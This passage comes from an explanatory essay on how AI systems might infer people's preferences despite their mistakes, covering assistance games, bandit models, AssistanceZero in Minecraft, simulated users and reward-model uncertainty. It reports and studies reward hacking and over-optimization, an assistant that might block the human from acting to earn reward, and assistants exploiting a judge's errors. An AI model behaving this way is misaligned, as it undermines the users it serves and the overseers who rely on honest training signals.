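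Few people would reject the value judgement here, which is that a rater who approves of a grasp wants the ball grasped, not just a video that looks like it. But the method corrects only for mistaken beliefs about what happened, so it doesn't help when a rater sees an answer exactly as it is and likes it because it flatters her.

### Intervening instead of watching

All these methods interpret choices that people would have made anyway. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what a system could learn by changing what happens to the person. Their simulated user chooses repeatedly among several options, each with a fixed but unknown probability of success. Before each choice, she samples a success rate for each option from her current beliefs. She then picks the option with the highest sampled rate, and the system observes only that choice.

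Some users have a constant bias in how they perceive results. They see a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ therefore seems to them to have a rate of

uμ + v(1 − μ).

If u is 1 and v is 0.5, an option that works 30% of the time seems to work 65% of the time. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does work 65% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users produce every possible sequence of choices with the same probability, however long the system watches. In their simulations, three methods of telling the users apart were right 50% of the time.

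Some users have confirmation bias, so the more they expect an option to succeed, the more likely they are to perceive a failure as a success. This can leave a user permanently stuck with a poor option. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much through bad choices as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

The system can reveal this bias by making one option fail repeatedly and checking whether the user abandons it. In the simulation, users start out expecting the option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 failures in a row, an unbiased user's estimate falls to 23%, while a user who perceives all 16 as successes raises hers to 95% and keeps choosing the option. Sixteen rounds were enough to separate the two types well when the system dictated the choices, and 27 were enough when it waited for users to pick the option themselves.

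These numbers come from an extreme bias. At the start of the test, the biased users had about a 1 in 3,600 chance of perceiving a failure correctly, and the chance shrank as their confidence grew. For some weaker biases, 600 rounds were not enough to detect them. The test can also miss constant biases. If a user sometimes overlooks successes but always recognizes failures, she perceives forced failures just as an unbiased user does. Whether a system could detect confirmation bias just by watching users is still an open question.

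So the intervention shows only whether the user discounts bad news about an option she trusts, and only if the model includes all the possible explanations for her behavior. Real people might stick with a failing option out of habit, patience or loyalty. They might also be right to stick with it, since the system is faking the failures and the option hasn't become worse. A customer who keeps going to a good restaurant after several staged bad meals has judged the restaurant correctly. Calling her biased assumes that a sensible person would have believed the evidence the system gave her.

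Biechy and colleagues say that real systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that a run of 16 failures would drive most users away. They recommend low-stakes tests with the user's consent, using counter-evidence the user can check. They also point out that detecting a bias does not correct it or make the user better off.

### People who are still learning what they want

Some apparent mistakes are experiments. A person arranging a new desk tries several layouts, and her early choices are weak evidence of which one she will like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, where a human requests one of several options in each round and a robot decides which one she gets. She experiences the reward, but the robot sees only her requests.

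If a person already knew what she wanted and made only random errors, a robot could give her whatever she requested most often. If she is still learning what she likes, this method can fail permanently. Suppose she knows that her usual restaurant is good half the time, and she tries a new one without knowing that it is good 80% of the time. Her first meal there has a 20% chance of being bad. If it is bad and she always goes where her experience has been best so far, she never returns, and a robot that counts her requests concludes that she prefers the usual restaurant.

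If a robot knows that a person is still learning which option is best, it can occasionally have her retry options she has already tried. Chan and colleagues prove that some robot policy will eventually settle on the best option if she requests the best-performing option so far more often than any other. The robot keeps having her try every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follows her most frequent request.

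People who learn badly by themselves can be the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to stay with an option after a success and switch at random after a failure. A person who uses it alone will always spend a fixed share of rounds on poor options. But a robot helping them can infer from each request exactly how the last round went, so it can do the learning for them. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the person and robot together averaged 3.5 fewer successes than they would have had by always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 fewer for the best strategy without help.

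The result depends on the robot correctly modeling how the person learns. When it assumed that simulated learners already knew what they wanted, four of the five kinds of learner did worse than they did without help. Some incorrect models of learning were also harmful. Chan and colleagues used simple strategies in place of real human ones and call for research into how people actually learn.

How much a system can infer from a learner also depends on how she chooses after she finishes learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves that if we assume only that her average loss shrinks to zero, a system can find out which option is best but not by how much. Someone who values two films at 1 and 0.9 may end up always watching the first, and so may someone who values them at 1 and 0. If the learner instead ends up choosing by the Boltzmann rule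 with a β of 1, she picks the better film 52% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. A system that knows β can then infer the size of the gap from how often she picks the worse film.

These models assume that a person's later choices reflect her true preferences and that her earlier ones were part of finding out what those were. This assumption suits someone who discovers that she has always liked thrillers, but it is less clearly right for someone who comes to like them because a recommendation system kept showing them to her.

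### Asking people where they went wrong

Asking people which of their choices were mistakes would be simpler, and sometimes it clearly helps. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, customers rated the chatbot much lower after learning that a product lacked the feature they needed.

A judgement that a choice was a mistake is another label, and people can get it wrong. Suppose a user who picked a flattering answer later says she regrets it. If 80% of people who want accuracy would say this and 20% of people who want flattery would, her regret multiplies the odds that she wants accuracy by 4. If people who want flattery also like to seem serious, and 60% of them would say it, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.3. The system needs to know whether 20% or 60% is correct, which depends on how she errs when judging her own choices. Asking her about those errors would produce a third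 label, which could also be wrong. The regress ends only when designers decide to trust some judgement without deriving its reliability from another.

Designers can compare a person's original choice with a judgement made the next day, when the person has more information and the doughnut is out of sight. The later judgement is free of some of the pressures that affected the original choice. If the two disagree, at least one of them doesn't reflect a stable preference, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Designers who favour the calmer judgement are assuming that calm and information make people better judges of their own interests, which most people believe, at least about shopping.

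Language models can also choose differently in isolation than in the middle of a task. When Abels and colleagues gave the three models no instructions about what to value, the models' answers to standard test questions implied that a partner's money mattered about as much as their own, but their choices in the games gave it almost no weight. The researchers point out that such tests do predict behaviour in people, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to humans. It still shows that a system trained on answers and one trained on actions could learn opposite things about the same agent.

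A language model could also supply knowledge about human error, since its training text includes more descriptions of temptation, regret and self-deception than a designer could list. Lang and Forré propose using this kind of knowledge to model raters' beliefs. But a language model learns about mistakes from what people have written, so its assessments still derive from human judgements. They could nonetheless be more consistent and better informed than those of a hurried rater. If developers have also trained the model to please raters, however, what it classifies as a mistake may already reflect the biases it is supposed to correct.

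### How well people read one another

The best reply to the regress is that people constantly use imperfect behaviour to work out what others want despite it, and do so well enough to buy presents, raise children and work together. On this view, a system needs only the assumptions that people already share, and doesn't have to justify them from first principles.

Evans and colleagues have some evidence for shared assumptions. They showed 120 people two walks that suggested a preference for the café, followed by either the walk that ended at the second doughnut shop or one that took a long way round to the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another experiment, people saw similar walks without the earlier ones and wrote their own explanations. Most fell into categories that the model could represent, such as not knowing that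 a shop was open, and the three most plausible categories under the model were also people's top three.

The third experiment used the series of two doughnut visits and one café visit. Of 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, which the paper compares with the model's 59%. The match is less informative than it looks, because the 54% has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so the group may have been evenly split, and because the share of people who chose the café is a different quantity from the model's confidence. The walkers were imaginary, so the experiments can test whether people and the model agree, but not whether either is right.

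Even so, the reply is a strong one. People interpreted the walks in terms of beliefs, wants and temptations, and they agreed on much of it. A system that interpreted behavior the same way would avoid the absurd explanations that the impossibility theorems allow. Evans and colleagues relied on human judges because they assumed that people interpret behavior well in simple, familiar situations. They also list finding an alternative standard as a priority, since they want systems to help where human values are complicated and choices are far from optimal. In those cases, people no longer share the same assumptions. Two friends who agree about a doughnut may disagree about whether a third friend would be better off without her religious conversion or her loyalty to a difficult parent.

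### When correcting mistakes means choosing an ideal

For some purposes, it is enough to infer what a person wanted at the time. What counts as a mistake matters more when the target is her idealized preferences, because the system models the ideal person by removing mistakes from the actual one. A different list of mistakes therefore produces a different ideal.

In the formula for the flattery example, the pleasure of praise can go into the reward, as something the user values, or into the bias b, as something that distorts her judgement. Every prediction is the same either way. But the ideal user may still want to hear that her poem is good if the pleasure is part of the reward, while she wants to know what is wrong with the poem if it is part of b.

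The same problem arises even when the system has an exact model of how a person decides. For the earlier example of the woman near the doughnut shops, with k equal to 1 and the doughnut worth 6, the table shows which option she prefers, depending on the moment from which one judges.

| Full value of the café meal | As she sets out | At the door of the second shop | With no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
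| 15 | Café | Doughnut | Café |
| 10 | Doughnut | Doughnut | Café |

When the meal is worth 15, she changes her mind on the way, and it seems natural to side with her original plan. When it is worth 10, she goes straight to the nearer doughnut shop, as she intended. A system that follows the undiscounted values would still count this as a mistake and steer her to the café, because its designers chose an ideal of patience in which a delay of a few steps shouldn't matter. More data about her behaviour would not settle whether that ideal is right.

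Once the designers have chosen a standard, which option meets it is a matter of fact, and data can show that they were wrong about the person giving feedback. Some beliefs are errors by any reasonable standard, such as thinking that a robot hand is holding a ball when it isn't. The designers' choice matters most for traits such as impatience, partiality, habit and enjoyment of praise, which some people would want a system to correct and others would want it to respect.

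People sometimes indicate which of their conflicting preferences they would rather act on. Evans and colleagues' model includes a walker who expects to be tempted by a doughnut shop and takes a longer route to the café to avoid it. Her detour is evidence that, while planning, she regards her later craving as something to guard against. A system that helped her avoid the shop would be applying her own standard, but it would still be favoring her preference when she planned the route over the one she would have had at the shop door.

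## Whether a trained network can be made to work this way

In the theory, designers program a system to track hypotheses about what a person wants. The robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe, for example, stores a probability for each shape the human might be building and updates it by Bayes's rule after every move. Developers of large AI systems instead take a network with billions of adjustable weights, score its behaviour on many examples, and change the weights to raise the score. If the finished network contains something like a posterior over θ, it formed during training without anyone designing it.

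Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 work on learning people's biases, thinks well of the assistance games framework but gives the way training works as his main reason for not working on it. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and the intelligence lies in the program it finds. For assistance games to make that program safe, the program itself has to keep track of what people might want and narrow this down by watching them. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs, and many different programs do the same thing on those inputs.

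Suppose developers reward a chatbot for helping users who make vague requests. One network might work out what the user could mean and ask a question when the possibilities call for different answers. A second network might only have learned that asking a question first earns a better score when the request is short. Both ask the same questions in training. If a user later tells the system to stop halfway through a task, the first network can treat this as evidence about what she wants, while the second has learned nothing that applies.

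Shah would be more enthusiastic if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, where designers could write the uncertainty in. The argument shows that a good score doesn't guarantee the right kind of reasoning, but not that training usually produces the wrong kind. It applies equally to any method that selects networks by their behaviour, including RLHF.

### How assistance games lost ground

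"The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" (2019) is about people who are still learning what they like. In an ordinary assistance game, the robot needs a probability distribution over the human's possible rewards. If the human is still learning, the robot needs a much larger distribution, over what she might currently believe about her own rewards. Standard solvers at the time kept the robot's beliefs in an explicit table and scaled badly, so Lawrence Chan and colleagues instead trained a recurrent network, which carries information from each step to the next and can learn what to track. On some of the small problems, Chan also ran an exact solver for hours and confirmed that the network's strategy was optimal. Training can therefore find the right behaviour in simple games, though this check doesn't show how the network produces it.

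Few researchers built on the paper. By 2022, RLHF had become the default, with no human acting alongside the system and no explicit uncertainty about what people wanted. In a 2026 retrospective, Chan concludes that assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and that the theory hadn't been very fruitful. The second part, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, still defends the idea that systems need to model how people fall short of rationality. But it was never obvious how to turn that idea into a usable algorithm, and Chan says that training a network as a black box avoided the question.

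This is one participant's explanation of why researchers moved on. It doesn't show that the approach can't work at a larger scale, and some researchers have since tried it.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft. A human and an assistant move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, placing and breaking blocks to build a house, but only the human can see the blueprint. An action that brings the grid closer to the blueprint earns both players a point, and one that takes it further away loses them a point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20.

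The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a network's more successful actions more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house from a visible blueprint, but when the blueprint was hidden, the assistant contributed nothing. The reward was too noisy to learn from, because it depended on both players' actions and because even a sensible guess about the blueprint was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

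The researchers raised the assistant's contribution to 7% of the house by rewarding it only for its own actions and adding a training signal for placing correct blocks. They warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded this way may earn more reward by preventing the human from acting so that it can act instead.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves before choosing one. The search has to know what each move is worth and what the human will do next, and both depend on the hidden blueprint. The network therefore has four outputs, known as heads:

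- the assistant's most promising actions
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- the probability of each type of block at each location in the blueprint
- the probability of each action the human might take next.

The search estimates the reward for an action by averaging over possible blueprints:

expected reward = Σ R(action; θ) × p(θ | history).

Suppose the network gives a 70% probability that an empty location should contain stone. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the probability were 40%, placing stone would be worth −0.2 points, so the assistant would do better to work elsewhere until it learns more from the human's actions.

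The network learns these probabilities by training on the true blueprint, θ. The penalty for each prediction is −log p(θ | history), which is smallest on average when the predicted probabilities match the Bayesian posterior for the training houses and the simulated human. Training can therefore produce an approximate posterior without anyone programming the calculation, as long as the trainer knows θ.

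The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

An AssistanceZero network without recurrent memory built nothing useful, so the assistant's success depends on what it has seen the human do earlier.

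When the researchers switched off the search after training and used only the first head, the assistant performed just as well. Running it this way takes less compute, but Shah's argument then applies again. With the search, the predicted blueprint is demonstrably used to calculate each action. Without it, the network goes straight from the history to an action, and the beliefs it outputs through a separate head need not determine its choice. It behaves like a system that reasons about θ on houses similar to those in training, but nothing guarantees that it would do so on other houses.

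### Choosing a simulated human

Training also required a human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to maximise reward, one of them by a method that approximates Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Three imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with tree search. The recordings covered 18 sessions in which five people built houses, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions.

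The table shows the two reward-based models and the best version of each other kind of model. Prediction error is cross-entropy, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to real people's actions.

| Human model | Prediction error for people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
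| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast. Assistants that trained with them did worst when paired with the full range of simulated humans. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real builders. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with search and was trained on all 18 sessions.

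So few recordings were enough partly because everyone in them was building from a blueprint, so the researchers knew what each person was trying to do. Shah and colleagues also had this information in the experiments where they learned a planner from tasks with known goals. Researchers would not have it for recordings of people making career decisions.

In the final test, 16 people each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. They rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant, and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong blocks, as a system should if it treats a correction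 as evidence about the whole plan.

The study is small, but the gap between the two AI assistants is large. The study shows an advantage over supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage that comes before RLHF, but doesn't test against RLHF itself. Laidlaw and colleagues left it out because raters would have had to judge single actions out of context, such as whether moving left was better than moving up.

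### Learning guarantees

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human learns her current θ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies chosen in hindsight.

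Checking every pair is hopeless even in small games. With ten possible values of θ and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players that together earn at least

(1 − 1/e) × (benchmark total) − shortfall.

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 63%. The shortfall grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human tell the assistant which strategy to use, the shortfall grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to √T.

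The 63% figure comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's strategy pairs each human action with a response, and for any θ the human picks the action whose result suits her best. Each extra pair helps her less when she already has good ones to choose from. Efficient algorithms for problems with this structure can guarantee 63% of the best possible value. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Particular games may be much easier than the worst case.

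The guarantee assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round, which a real assistant wouldn't and the robot in the original assistance game never does. It also assumes that the human follows an algorithm and that the sequence of θs is fixed before play starts, so the result doesn't cover a person whose preferences change because of what the assistant does. For preferences that can respond to earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what can be learned.

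### Practising with simulated users

AssistanceZero also relied on the true goal throughout training. The simulator picked a blueprint, gave it to the simulated human, scored every action against it, and used it to correct the network's predictions. To train language models in the same way, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing blueprints with written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play a user with the task, and another would read the description and judge whether the conversation accomplished the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of hidden tests.

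An assistant that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing, because the judge would check the result against the description. A programming assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the user wouldn't notice. But the judge's score is now the target, so the assistant will learn the judge's mistakes instead of the raters'.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method. Its simulated user has a hidden goal, such as an existing article that the assistant has to help recreate. Each of the assistant's answers is rewarded according to how the next few turns of the conversation go. The reward combines success at the task with a judge's rating of interactivity, minus a penalty for length. A trained assistant with 8 billion parameters performed 18.5% better on average than the same model simply told to ask questions. This is a relative gain from a low base, as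 accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, which is less surprising because training had rewarded it.

The better evidence comes from 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a related objective that rewards task success and penalises the user's effort, measured by the number of turns and message length.

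Success with simulated users doesn't always carry over to real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used a method very close to the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The judge sees a written statement of the user's intent, but the assistant doesn't. They trained several copies of one assistant and varied only the simulated user. One copy was trained with a language model instructed to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on users' messages from real conversations.

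Practising with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the assistant trained this way to the untrained version only 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained version 58% of the time, and to the one that had practised with the role-playing model 57% of the time.

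*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) offers an explanation. Developers train language models to be good assistants, so when prompted to play users, they write cooperative, well-organized messages. Real users type as little as they can and sometimes phrase requests confusingly. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, while a larger fine-tuned simulator did. This agrees with the Minecraft result that a good human model needs recordings of real people. Role-playing simulators can still help, since Wu and colleagues used one and found benefits for real users.

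The study by Suh and colleagues measured success by which answer people preferred at each turn, so its outcome is a set of labels. It shows that people liked working with one assistant more than another, but not which assistant served them better in cases where they would approve a mistake. A similar problem could arise with a simulator described in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which writes a private first-person assessment of each answer, including ratings, before it replies. This may make simulated users more realistic, but if developers reward an assistant for high private ratings, the target is again approval, now from a simulated rater instead of a human.

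### Keeping the beliefs outside the network

Another response to Shah's argument is to leave the network as it is and write the uncertainty into a program around it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several hypotheses in ordinary language about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. The program then simulates how the user would answer a question under each hypothesis and estimates how much better the assistant could do with that answer. It asks the question only if the expected value of asking, minus the user's effort, is higher than the value of acting now.

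Suppose a user asks for an omelette, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance she wants ordinary milk in it and a 40% chance she wants non-dairy milk. The right choice is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking her subtracts 0.1 for the effort. Acting at once is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant asks. If it were 95% sure, it would act. If she could correct a mistake afterwards with the same 0.1 of effort, acting first would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant would act even at 60%.

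In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method that asked for less clarification overall when users could correct its answers.

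Ordinary reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did not develop this behaviour on their own. They generally asked for less clarification at higher reasoning effort, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve the answer rather than to check whether they had understood the request.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested REVOIR with real users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Unlike training alone, the design makes the assistant's hypotheses visible and ensures that they affect its decisions. But a trained network still proposes the hypotheses, weighs them and predicts the user's replies. If it never proposes the right hypothesis, or misjudges how people talk about what they want, the surrounding program will calculate correctly from bad inputs.

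### Uncertainty in reward models

Developers can also keep RLHF and make only the reward model uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways to do this, including ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods. The size of the network and the model it started from had the largest effect on the results, and many earlier studies could have gotten better results by starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards.

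*RewardUQ* measures the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of labels, and it assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. It therefore doesn't cover mistakes that most raters share. Even the uncertainty due to limited data is hard to estimate. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an ensemble of five has a typical error of about 71% in its estimate of the variance. They also point out that ordinary training gives the same label to a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99%.

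In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to deal with systematic errors as well. Their reward model breaks each score into non-negative factors, and the pressure to use only a few is meant to suppress misleading cues such as length. They report substantially less over-optimization, in which training raises the reward model's score without improving the answers. The method depends on the suppressed factors being the misleading ones, which is more plausible for length than for enjoyment of praise.

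The largest reported effect comes from a much simpler setting, small grid worlds. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to uncertain rewards, which cut reward hacking by 93.6% in these worlds. Reward hacking means scoring well on the learned reward without doing what people wanted.

None of these methods necessarily gives the finished assistant any uncertainty about its user. A cautious reward model changes which answers are favoured during training, but afterwards the assistant may still answer a vague request without asking anything, and it has no explicit posterior to update when the user objects.

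### What could replace the blueprint

A judge can compare a house with a blueprint or run hidden tests on a program, but it has no similar check for idealized preferences, because nobody can observe what a person would want on reflection. Designers could write descriptions of these preferences, but the judge would then miss anything they forgot to include, just as the engineer's reward function omitted lava.

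Developers could use judgements that people make after seeing the consequences of a choice. This worked for shoppers who needed a television with a particular feature. But the consequences of a career choice take years to appear, and by then the choice may have changed what the person values.

A language model could instead simulate the person after reflection. Developers can test a simulated user against recordings of real users, as Suh and colleagues did, but nobody has a recording of someone with full information and unlimited time to think. Agreement between several such simulations wouldn't show that they are accurate, since they may have learned the same assumptions from the same text.

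Designers who can't decide between ideals could train with more than one. In half the simulated conversations, the judge might count a user's enjoyment of praise as part of what the user wants, and in the other half as a distortion. If users behaved identically in both halves, a network with a prediction head like AssistanceZero's would give the two ideals equal probability, like the earlier system with two human models. Those probabilities would reflect only the designers' choice of training data.

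*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains a programming assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about changes she wants, without specifying what those changes are. The training uses only existing text and no inferred reward. In a study, 18 participants preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 31% higher rate. An assistant like this leaves important decisions to the user, so its designers don't need to know what she would decide on reflection. But they have to assume that she would rather have more control than a finished piece of work, which won't be true of every user or task.
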